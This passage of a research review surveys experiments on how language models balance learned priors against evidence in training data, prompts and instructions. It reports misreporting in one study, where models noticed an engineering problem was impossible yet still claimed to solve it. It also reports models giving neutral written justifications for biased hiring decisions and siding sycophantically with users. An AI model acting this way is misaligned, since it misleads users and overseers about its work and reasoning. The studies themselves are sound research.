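Small models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so their low shares in the random-error column don't mean that they preferred false solutions. Even on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability, while the largest gave it 99.7%. The model with 86 million weights therefore had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but none for correct solutions over a consistent false rule.

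The same contrast appeared in larger models of a different design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. They were correct 54.5% to 56.8% of the time when the errors were random, and 49.3% to 50.7% of the time when the errors followed one false rule.

With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct solution kept a 36.1% share, well above the 20% that frequency alone would give it. When the errors instead followed a consistent false rule, models favored the more frequent solution. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

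Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of this work. The most important was that models filter out a false system more strongly the more complicated it is, as they would if training favored whatever is easiest to compress. His main evidence was that when he replaced one false rule with two, the smallest model went from rating the correct solution above the wrong one in 47% of pairs to doing so in 79%. But with two rules the model splits the probability of error between two wrong solutions, so the correct one ranks above each of them more often even if it is no more probable than before. Its share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

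A later experiment kept a single false rule but varied the number of constants it stored from 1 to 64, with similar results. The correct share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one error that appeared, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the errors the rule could have produced.

He also withdrew the claim that models lean toward consistent false rules, because of the length difference mentioned earlier. Using only solutions of equal length, as in the last column of the table, removes about half of the shortfall from 50%. The random-error column contradicts the remaining claim, that the preference for correct solutions appears at every model size.

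How predictable the errors are does seem to matter. In another experiment, one visible digit in the problem determined which of several possible errors appeared, and the correct solution's share fell to 43–45% in all five larger models. The models may just have become less certain of the arithmetic, rather than learned to treat the errors as correct. In one of them, the correct solution still received 65% when compared only with the error that the digit selected.

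If these results carry over to ordinary text, training partly filters out scattered errors, such as misremembered dates, because each writer gets them wrong differently. It would not filter out widely copied mistakes or false theories that their supporters apply consistently. Consistency isn't the whole explanation, though, since one false rule did lose out to the truth, as noted earlier. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for instance by changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favored the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

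Errors in real text may also cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzed news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence about mistakes, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the article. An accurate report that a meeting did not take place also counts as "false".

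### From the answer to its use

Repeating a false claim can change a model's direct answers more than its decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued the training of eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching models on true statements instead. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

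Tian and Rizoiu then used the models in a guessing game with eight city cards. A model answers seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The misled models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matching models' answers did. The rule can correct one wrong answer, which accounts for some of the difference, but the smallest model's answers favored the false capital on only 42% of the individual questions that separated it from the true one. By the working definition of belief, these models asserted the false claim but only partly reasoned from it.

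Correcting a model's direct answers did not always correct its decisions. After further training on the true facts, one model first trained on false statements preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A matching model that had never seen the false statements picked the right card 88.4% of the time after the same extra training. This result comes from three runs of one small model, and it did not recur when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them.

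Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would miss the other eight.

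### Results that nobody published

Counting claims in a corpus can't reveal what is missing from it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, describes publication bias as a property of the training text and defines a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan puts the published success rate at about 92%. The replication rate was about 36% in an attempt to repeat 100 studies, a gap of 0.56. He estimates gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan calls these order-of-magnitude figures, and a failed replication doesn't prove that a hypothesis is false. Still, a model that used the published success rate as its prior for a new psychological hypothesis would start at odds of 11.5 to 1 in favor. The replication rate supports odds of about 0.56 to 1, about 20 times lower.

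Sometimes the missing evidence appears later. Many papers reported "ego depletion," the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it. In 2016, a large study across many laboratories found little support for it. A model that went by the number of papers would still conclude that the effect is real. To agree with the later study, it would have to allow for the fact that laboratories often published nothing when they found no effect.

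## Prompt experiments: evidence that contradicts what the model expects

A model that has learned a popular claim may still contradict it when the prompt contains good evidence against it. Researchers can test this without access to the training text. They record a model's answer to a question, add information to the prompt that contradicts that answer, and see how much the answer changes.

### Coin flips

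Coin flips make a clean test because Bayes' rule gives the exact right answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 50 versions of a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favored heads. Word frequency probably contributes, since some of the models have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", which suggests that "tails" was the rarer word. If writers mention heads more often, the preference may be accurate as a prediction of text, even though it misstates the odds of a coin flip.

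Gupta and colleagues then told the models how often the coin lands on heads. This had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Post-trained models came closer to the stated rate, especially when it was 0% or 100%, but were still biased toward heads.

Listing the results of actual flips worked better than stating a rate. Three results brought Llama 3.1's predictions much closer to the coin's true rate, though even 100 did not make them match it. Larger models had no advantage, and in the Pythia family, the version with 12 billion weights mostly did worse than the smaller ones.

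How far a prediction should move follows from the same calculation as in Box's example of the ten trials, with the prior counted as α heads and β tails already seen. After n real flips with k heads, the result is

expected rate of heads = (α + k) / (α + β + n).

Suppose a model's prior puts the probability of heads at 70%, with the weight of ten flips (a beta prior with α = 7 and β = 3). Three tails in a row should lower its estimate to 7/13, or 54%. If the coin's true rate of heads is 20%, then 100 flips will typically include about 20 heads, and starting from the same prior, the estimate should end at 27/110, or about 25%. Even with perfect updating, the estimate would still be about five points too high because of the prior.

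The models' actual predictions fit a modified rule better, in which α and β are both multiplied by a factor γ before each new flip is added. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1. The best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, and for Llama 3.1 they were 0.88 before post-training and 0.47 after it. Starting from the same 7 and 3, three tails would lower the predicted chance of heads to 50% with γ = 0.88 and to 27% with γ = 0.47.

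Under this rule, the total weight of everything seen so far levels off at 1/(1 − γ), which is about eight flips for the first version of Llama and two for the second. So these models lose their bias toward heads because old information of every kind fades, and a well-founded prior would fade just as quickly. Some forgetting was appropriate, since Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to a sequence in which the coin's probability of heads switched halfway from 75% to 25%. They conclude that most of the models' errors come from poor starting points rather than poor updating. A model could do well on this test without assessing whether its starting point was sound.

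### How far a sentence can move a fact

Models have met many facts thousands of times in training, and others only once or twice. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a way to measure how firmly a model holds each one. They put many different sentences in front of the same question and define the question's susceptibility as

χ = H(A) − H(A | C),

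where A is the model's answer, C is the added sentence, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who doesn't know which sentence the model read, and H(A | C) is the average uncertainty for someone who does.

For example, suppose half of the added sentences name one city as a country's capital and half name another. A model that always repeats the city it has just read has a susceptibility of log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two equally likely answers. A model whose answers don't depend on the sentence scores 0. One that assigns 75% probability to the named city and 25% to the other scores 0.13, so the added sentences can change a model's answers a fair amount even when its score is low.

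Du and colleagues measured how easily context changes Pythia models' answers to 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's official language is. Half of the names in the questions were real and half were invented. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none.

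They also counted how often each name appeared within 50 words of its answer in the Pile, Pythia's training data. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The clearest pattern was that susceptibility ranged from low to high for rare pairs but was seldom high for very common ones.

Like the correlations between frequency and recall, this pattern fits both a frequency bias and a careful weighing of evidence, because susceptibility doesn't measure whether an answer moves toward the truth. More tellingly, on yes-or-no questions, adding the word "definitely" to a sentence shifted most models' answers further, although the word adds no evidence.

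### Documents that disagree with the model

Earlier experiments on these conflicts seemed to disagree. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, but Jian Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that models followed one about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that such experiments put models in different situations.

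When a prompt contains only a document and a question, the quality of the document should matter most. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the original answer, while Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer. If the model has already given its own answer, how often the fact appeared in its training data should matter most. If the user says which source to rely on, that instruction should outweigh everything else.

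Jeripity Venkata tested the last two predictions on five models, using 450 questions such as who directed a film. Each question came with one false sentence that named someone else. The table shows how often, in percent, the models adopted the false answer. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third whose subjects had the most.

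| Model | Sentence alone | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Most of the models were less likely to change their answers about famous facts once they had given an answer of their own. For the three commercial models, though, the user's instruction mattered far more than how famous the fact was. On the 100 questions used to test the instruction, GPT-5.5 repeated the false sentence in its prompt 98% of the time by default, and 6% of the time when the user asked for its own knowledge. The false sentences had therefore changed its answers without removing its knowledge. The models may have been reporting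 what the sentence said, since a user who pastes in a sentence and then asks a question may well want to know that.

These rates also include many questions that the models already got wrong without any document. GPT-5.5 was right on 62% of the questions without one, and DeepSeek V3 on 40%. Jeripity Venkata separated questions the model had answered correctly from those it hadn't, in a version of the test where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time when its earlier answer had been right, and 98.3% of the time when it had been wrong. For Claude the figures were 93.2% and 95.4%. Only Llama was clearly less likely to adopt the false answer when its earlier answer had been right (56.6%) than when it had been wrong (83.0%).

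Some of Llama's refusals were well founded. One false sentence named an Assyrian king who lived around 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator. Another named a man who died in 1954 as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008. To reject these, the model only had to compare dates it had probably learned.

### Graders with the wrong answer key

Developers often use one language model to grade another. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate agrees with the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong answer and checked whether 13 graders still followed it. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon's name with that of someone who never played football.

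Each grader was supposed to accept a candidate answer that matched a wrong reference and reject one that gave the true answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the true references to 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong ones, and Llama 3.3's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%.

A grader can score near 50% without guessing if it accepts only answers that are both true and in agreement with the reference. When the reference is false, such a grader rejects everything. It correctly rejects the true answer but wrongly rejects the one that matches the reference, so it scores exactly 50%. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell most on candidates that matched the wrong reference. A grader that ignored the reference altogether would score 0%. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must sometimes have accepted the true answer as well, against its instructions.

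Several comparisons suggest that the graders' own beliefs cause the loss of accuracy. When Lee and colleagues used a grader's own mistaken answer as the wrong reference, the loss almost disappeared. It was greater when the wrong reference was a famous name, and for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Randomly chosen wrong answers reduced accuracy more than plausible ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o scored 77.1% with plausible wrong references.

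A grader that relies on settled science when the reference contradicts it has a defensible belief but is doing the wrong task, because here the reference decides what counts as correct. A thoughtful human grader would follow the answer key and note that it looks wrong. The experiment allowed only a verdict of correct or incorrect, so it can't show whether a model would do the same.

Firmer instructions to follow the reference only partly helped GPT-4o, reducing its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. But models trained to reason at length did much better. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 49.3% with wrong references, while its reasoning counterpart scored 85.2%. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so by 2025 the failure had nearly disappeared in the strongest grader Lee and colleagues tested.

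### Why yielding is not the same as judging well

GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o at following a supplied reference even when the reference is false. A grader should do this, but it can be a fault in an assistant that answers questions.

Many assistants search for documents and paste them into the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested this method with false documents. Accuracy fell to 15.0% when they inserted common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. One of their examples is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "yes" after reading a document that says so has yielded to contrary evidence and is now wrong. If it answers "no" instead, it may have weighed the document and rejected it or just ignored it, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

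A high rate of yielding therefore can't be interpreted by itself. A model that accepts 98% of what it reads, true or false, would seem open-minded on a test where every document corrects a mistake and gullible on a test where every document is false. A model shows judgment only if it yields more often to true documents than to false ones, so an experiment has to include both kinds to test for it.

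A single sentence in a prompt usually shouldn't overturn a famous fact. If a model has good reason to hold the fact at odds of 999 to 1, it should reject the fact only if the sentence is about a thousand times as likely to appear if the fact is false as if it is true. This doesn't apply when the user wants the document's answer rather than the truth.

A model does no better by always trusting its memory over the documents it is given. Chen and colleagues altered 2,250 documents, for example by swapping names or shifting dates, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash along with questions. The model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly with the altered documents and 44.7% without any documents, so even the altered documents were more useful than its memory. They evidently still contained much that was true, and the model would have done best to accept that and reject the rest.

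Telling the model to override the document when the document contradicted established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%. A five-step procedure raised it to 78.1%. The model writes down the answer the document implies, writes down its own answer, compares the two, identifies the claim on which they differ, and resolves the conflict. Nearly all of the gain came from cases with swapped names or logical contradictions. Shifted dates and distracting additions lowered accuracy about as much as before.

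The procedure also improved the accuracy of three Claude models by 2 to 5 points. But when Chen and colleagues tampered with the written steps, only Gemini's final answers changed much. The Claude models' answers apparently depended less on their written account of how the conflict was settled.

### Riddles with the trick removed

A prompt can also contradict a model's expectations without any false document if it resembles a familiar problem but differs in one detail. The question itself then contains all the evidence, so whether to trust a source isn't an issue. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would be correct. For example, a fly without wings is called "a walk", but the altered riddle is about a fly with wings, so the answer is just "a fly".

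Nine models received both versions ten times each and were asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Of their mistakes on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. The 100 people who tried a few riddles each did better on the altered ones, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones.

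Looking for a trick might be reasonable, since nearly every text that reads like a riddle has one. Many of the altered questions also still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests something odd. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could be rational inference from the form of the question, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. This seems right. If a cowboy rides in on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, and that should outweigh even a very strong expectation of a pun.

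The best evidence that memory causes the errors comes from a separate test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The closer a model came to reciting a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. Each one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the genuine riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one.

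Yet memorizing a riddle does not make the mistake inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly and solved at least 96% of the genuine ones. On the altered riddles, Opus scored 34.6% and Gemini 86.0%. Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, so these results describe quick answers, and they do not explain what Gemini does differently.

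### One puzzle in three versions

A model may fail an altered puzzle because its memory of the original misleads it, or because it can't solve the altered version at all. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations with a third version that keeps the logic of the altered puzzle but changes the setting.

One of the originals describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color?

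Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2. The difference between any two counts therefore either stays the same or changes by 3, so its remainder after division by 3 never changes. If all the chameleons ended up one color, the other two counts would both be 0, so their difference must have started as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

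In the altered version, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can pair off, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon, so the answer is yes and the argument about remainders is unnecessary. The third version is the same puzzle with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

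OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to the altered chameleon puzzle, but its reasoning was flawed. It found that the argument about remainders did not rule out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible. But failing to rule something out does not prove that it can happen, and the model never mentioned the simple pairing that does prove it. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted this as a success.

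Malek and colleagues wrote easy versions of 97 well-known puzzles. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the easy versions. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the easy versions. Malek and colleagues also wrote the reworded version for 64 puzzles with short answers, and the table gives the percentage correct on those.

| Model | Original | Made easy | Made easy and reworded |
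|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this part of the study improved by 5 to 19 points after the rewording. That supports the explanation from memory, because the logic had not changed. But memory may not be the whole explanation, since rewording recovered only 9 of the 27 points that o1 had lost. The smallest gain, 5 points, is also only about three puzzles. Malek and colleagues had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash draft the reworded versions before checking them by hand, and those models may have phrased the puzzles in ways that suit language models.

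*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with another set of puzzles. It tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants, each with a new answer. The strongest models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, where they often repeated the original puzzle's solution. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

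### Where current models stand

Models have improved quickly on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a test of 544 questions that are simple for people and on which a leading model's failure is surprising. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

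The questions come in families of four similar ones. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five models' average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Scattered mistakes would produce about the same drop, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. The lower average therefore isn't evidence of a hidden weakness on particular variants, but it matters to anyone who needs a system to be right every time. Weaker models dropped much further, scoring up to 80 points below the share of families in which they could get at least one answer right.

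Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Misreading a picture is a different problem from trusting a popular claim. Kelly and colleagues measured reliability in general, so a wrong answer on their test may have nothing to do with what was common in the training text.

Together with the earlier experiments, these results suggest that some failures have faded more than others. GPT-5 had largely stopped overriding the reference when it graded answers. In the first half of 2026, most leading models still failed altered riddles when they answered without extended reasoning, though Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of the riddles right. The car wash questions of Hu and colleagues showed that reasoning had not entirely removed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always accepted a false sentence, and greater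 ability may not change this, since users often want the model to follow the supplied text. Nobody has repeated the coin experiment in the same form on the largest commercial models, because it requires access to the probabilities behind each word.

Models could also learn from text to expect that a problem written like an exercise has a solution. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on pairs of nearly identical engineering problems, one solvable and one impossible. Newer models were not consistently more accurate than older ones. Some models noticed that a problem was impossible but still reported solving it, so their final answers followed the expectation despite the evidence they had found against it.

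## Instruction experiments: asking a model to set its prior aside

A user who suspects that a model is relying on its expectations can tell it to stop. In the experiments with false documents, one instruction made GPT-5.5 answer from memory instead of repeating what it had read. Instructions to do the opposite and set expectations aside have had much less consistent effects.

### Counting, ciphers and acronyms

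Zhang and colleagues tested such an instruction on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using three tasks, each with one right answer. In the counting task, the model counts a row of identical letters, such as 23 m's. In the shift cipher task, it decodes a word by moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. In the acronym task, it joins the first letters of a list of words, so "clotted outcast maestro parrots outlast subzero ennoble" gives COMPOSE.

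Models' accuracy at decoding and counting depends on how common the answer is in ordinary text, although it shouldn't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. Llama 3 counted letters accurately when the number of letters was a multiple of ten, but scored 0% at most other lengths.

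The "infidel" mistake described earlier happens at the last step, when the model copies out the decoded letters. The coded word is "jogjefm", with each letter shifted one place forward in the alphabet. The model correctly writes j → i, o → n, g → f, j → i, e → d, f → e and m → l. It should then start the answer with the token "inf", but it writes "in" and then "field".

Zhang and colleagues added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the end of the prompt (followed by "on the output" for the cipher). They also tried finetuning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

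| | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| With the instruction | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Whole model finetuned | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Best single layer finetuned | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The instruction roughly quadrupled accuracy on the first and third tasks. The gain on the cipher is small enough to be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about one point. This is surprising because the model writes down the correct letters in the cipher task before answering. If the instruction had led the model to rely on its working over the familiar word, the cipher should have been the easiest task to fix. Zhang and colleagues did not test a neutral instruction such as "work carefully", so some of the improvement on the other tasks may come from more careful work in general.

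### Whether the model had already computed the answer

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 already had the information it needed and that its prior led it away from the right answer. The instruction supports this conclusion because it contains no information about the letters in the row or the words in the list.

Their second argument comes from finetuning. They split the questions so that no test answer appeared in training. A model that correctly reports 43 letters after this training can't have memorized 43 as an answer, so they infer that it already represented rows of that length. Finetuning also helped much more on these three tasks than on multiplying three-digit numbers or writing a letter a given number of times, where the prior has little influence. Afterward, the model no longer did best at multiples of ten. Its accuracy fell as the rows got longer, as one would expect if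 it were really counting.

But the finetuned model could have learned a method instead of gaining access to an answer it already had. It saw 2,000 to 8,000 examples, 50 times each. That may be enough to learn to join first letters, a skill that works just as well on new words, and a rule learned from rows of 42 and 44 letters may extend to 43. Zhang and colleagues accept that finetuning taught some ability to do the tasks, because it also brought improvement where the prior mattered little. It may also have given the model a new expectation for this one task, that any number is possible, without making it more doubtful about anything else. (Whether finetuning can produce doubt of a general kind is a question for training experiments.)

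Probes might have settled the matter by reading the answer directly from the model's internal activations. They did well when the training and test questions shared answers. When the two sets had no answers in common, the probes' accuracy started at chance and fell to 0% as training went on. This drop suggests that the probes were learning to produce only the answers in their training set, which were always wrong on the test. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the activations lacked the count.

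Other probes have succeeded. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, could read the number of an animal's legs with 95% accuracy from the image-processing stage of vision language models. Leg counts take only a few values, so a probe's training data can easily include all of them. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), an external readout recovered the exact count more often than the model stated it, but only in three of six models. Some models therefore seem to contain information that they don't state on some tasks. The cipher needs no probe because the letters are in the model's own text.

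Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the prior's influence by adjusting the model's activations directly. Removing a direction associated with token frequency raised counting accuracy to 19.8% but lowered acronym accuracy to 6.7%. A second method, meant to make the model favor the prompt over its memory, lowered accuracy on both tasks. These results suggest that the model has no simple internal control for the prior that a user's instruction could have been adjusting.

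### Telling a model to count what it sees

Pictures allow a stricter test because the right answer is clear, as in a photograph of a rabbit with four ears. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images for *CounterCount*, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In about 77% of their mistakes, the models gave the usual number.

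The researchers then warned the models that some images had been edited and might show unrealistic numbers, and told them to count only what they could see. Average accuracy on the altered images rose to 53.8%. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 39.1% to 34.3%, so a warning that described the problem exactly removed only about one in eight of those answers. Letting four of the models reason first helped by a similar amount. Increasing the models' internal attention to the altered part did too, which suggests that they had picked up some of the evidence but underused it.

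Vo and colleagues had found similar results in 2025 with older models. Asking the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped. Examples of other altered animals didn't help either, and some models replied by questioning whether the examples were valid.

### Moral self-correction

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) had earlier asked models to set aside social stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model must choose who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right choice is "can't be determined". Asking for an unbiased answer, and having the model first reason about how to give one, cut the bias score of a 175-billion-parameter model by 84%. The ability appeared in models with at least 22 billion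 parameters.

On questions like this, asking for an unbiased answer nearly reveals the answer, because only one option favors nobody. A second test had no such option. The model had to decide whether to admit a student to a law school course, and by default it was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and the reasoning, it became 7 points more likely. The model adjusted in the right direction, but by about three times as much as equal treatment required.

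Later work has mostly narrowed the claim, although *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) found the ability in models below the 22-billion-parameter threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concluded that models make poor use of outside feedback when they correct themselves. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Guangliang Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that models can detect a moral fault in their output but struggle to identify its cause, and traced successful corrections to shortcuts in the wording of the training examples.

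The most practical objection to relying on instructions is that they can fail in realistic hiring tasks. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that anti-bias instructions work in simple résumé-screening tests. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite the same instructions. The differences favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral justifications. Editing the activations that represent race and gender kept the differences below 2.5%.

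### Answering as if one didn't know

A model that follows an instruction to ignore someone's race gives the answer it would have given without that information. Researchers can find that answer by deleting the information and asking again. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this for 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each came in eight versions that differed only in race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither.

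They measured each answer by its log-odds, log(P(yes)/P(no)), and recorded how far it was from the blinded answer. The table gives the average distance.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer a version with them removed, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

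If the blinded answer is "yes" with 50% probability, a distance of 1.34 moves it to 79% or 21%, and a distance of 3.85 moves it to 98% or 2%. These distances can exaggerate the practical effect, since going from 99% to 99.9% is a distance of 2.3 but doesn't change the decision. But every instruction moved the models further from the answers they were supposed to reproduce, and the most explicit request moved them furthest.

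The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups. The two results are compatible because a model can treat groups more equally on average while changing many individual decisions for no good reason. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67, but disfavored them by 1.95 when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. Some instructions also made the models more likely to say "yes" to everyone. This may explain part of the extra distance, since a warning about discrimination could make a model say "yes" more often regardless of the information it has about the applicant.

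To give its blinded answer, a model would have to determine how much the information changed its answer in that case, and in which direction. Suppose mentioning an applicant's gender adds 2 to the log-odds in one scenario and subtracts 2 in another. The average effect is zero, so correcting for the average would leave both answers wrong. The model has no record of what it would have answered without the information, and the words it is supposed to ignore are still in the prompt, affecting the calculation. People who know how something turned out have the same trouble judging what they would have predicted beforehand. Christian and Mazor point out that a more capable model may do no better, because the system it has to simulate is also more complicated.

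Unlike a person, a model can get the blinded answer by asking a copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool that sends a question to a fresh copy with no memory of the conversation. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. The questions they sent often revealed the person's gender through "he" or "she". When the researchers supplied the answer from a properly blinded copy, both models usually adopted it. Their answers were then closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and significant differences between groups disappeared.

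Christian and Mazor also tested disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, in which the model had to side with the user or the other person. Instructions left Qwen heavily biased toward the user, and "don't be sycophantic" biased GPT-4.1 against the user. GPT-4.1 accepted a blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. They take such gaps as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. But the model giving the final answer still knew which side the user was on, so the same unnoticed influence could explain the gap.

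### Knowledge that nobody can delete from the prompt

A blinded copy works for race and gender because that information is in the prompt and can be left out. A fresh copy still has the claims the model absorbed in pretraining, because it has the same weights.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Zehan Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an instruction works by itself in that situation. The researchers gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and others afterward. A model that followed the instruction perfectly should forecast both groups about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between them.

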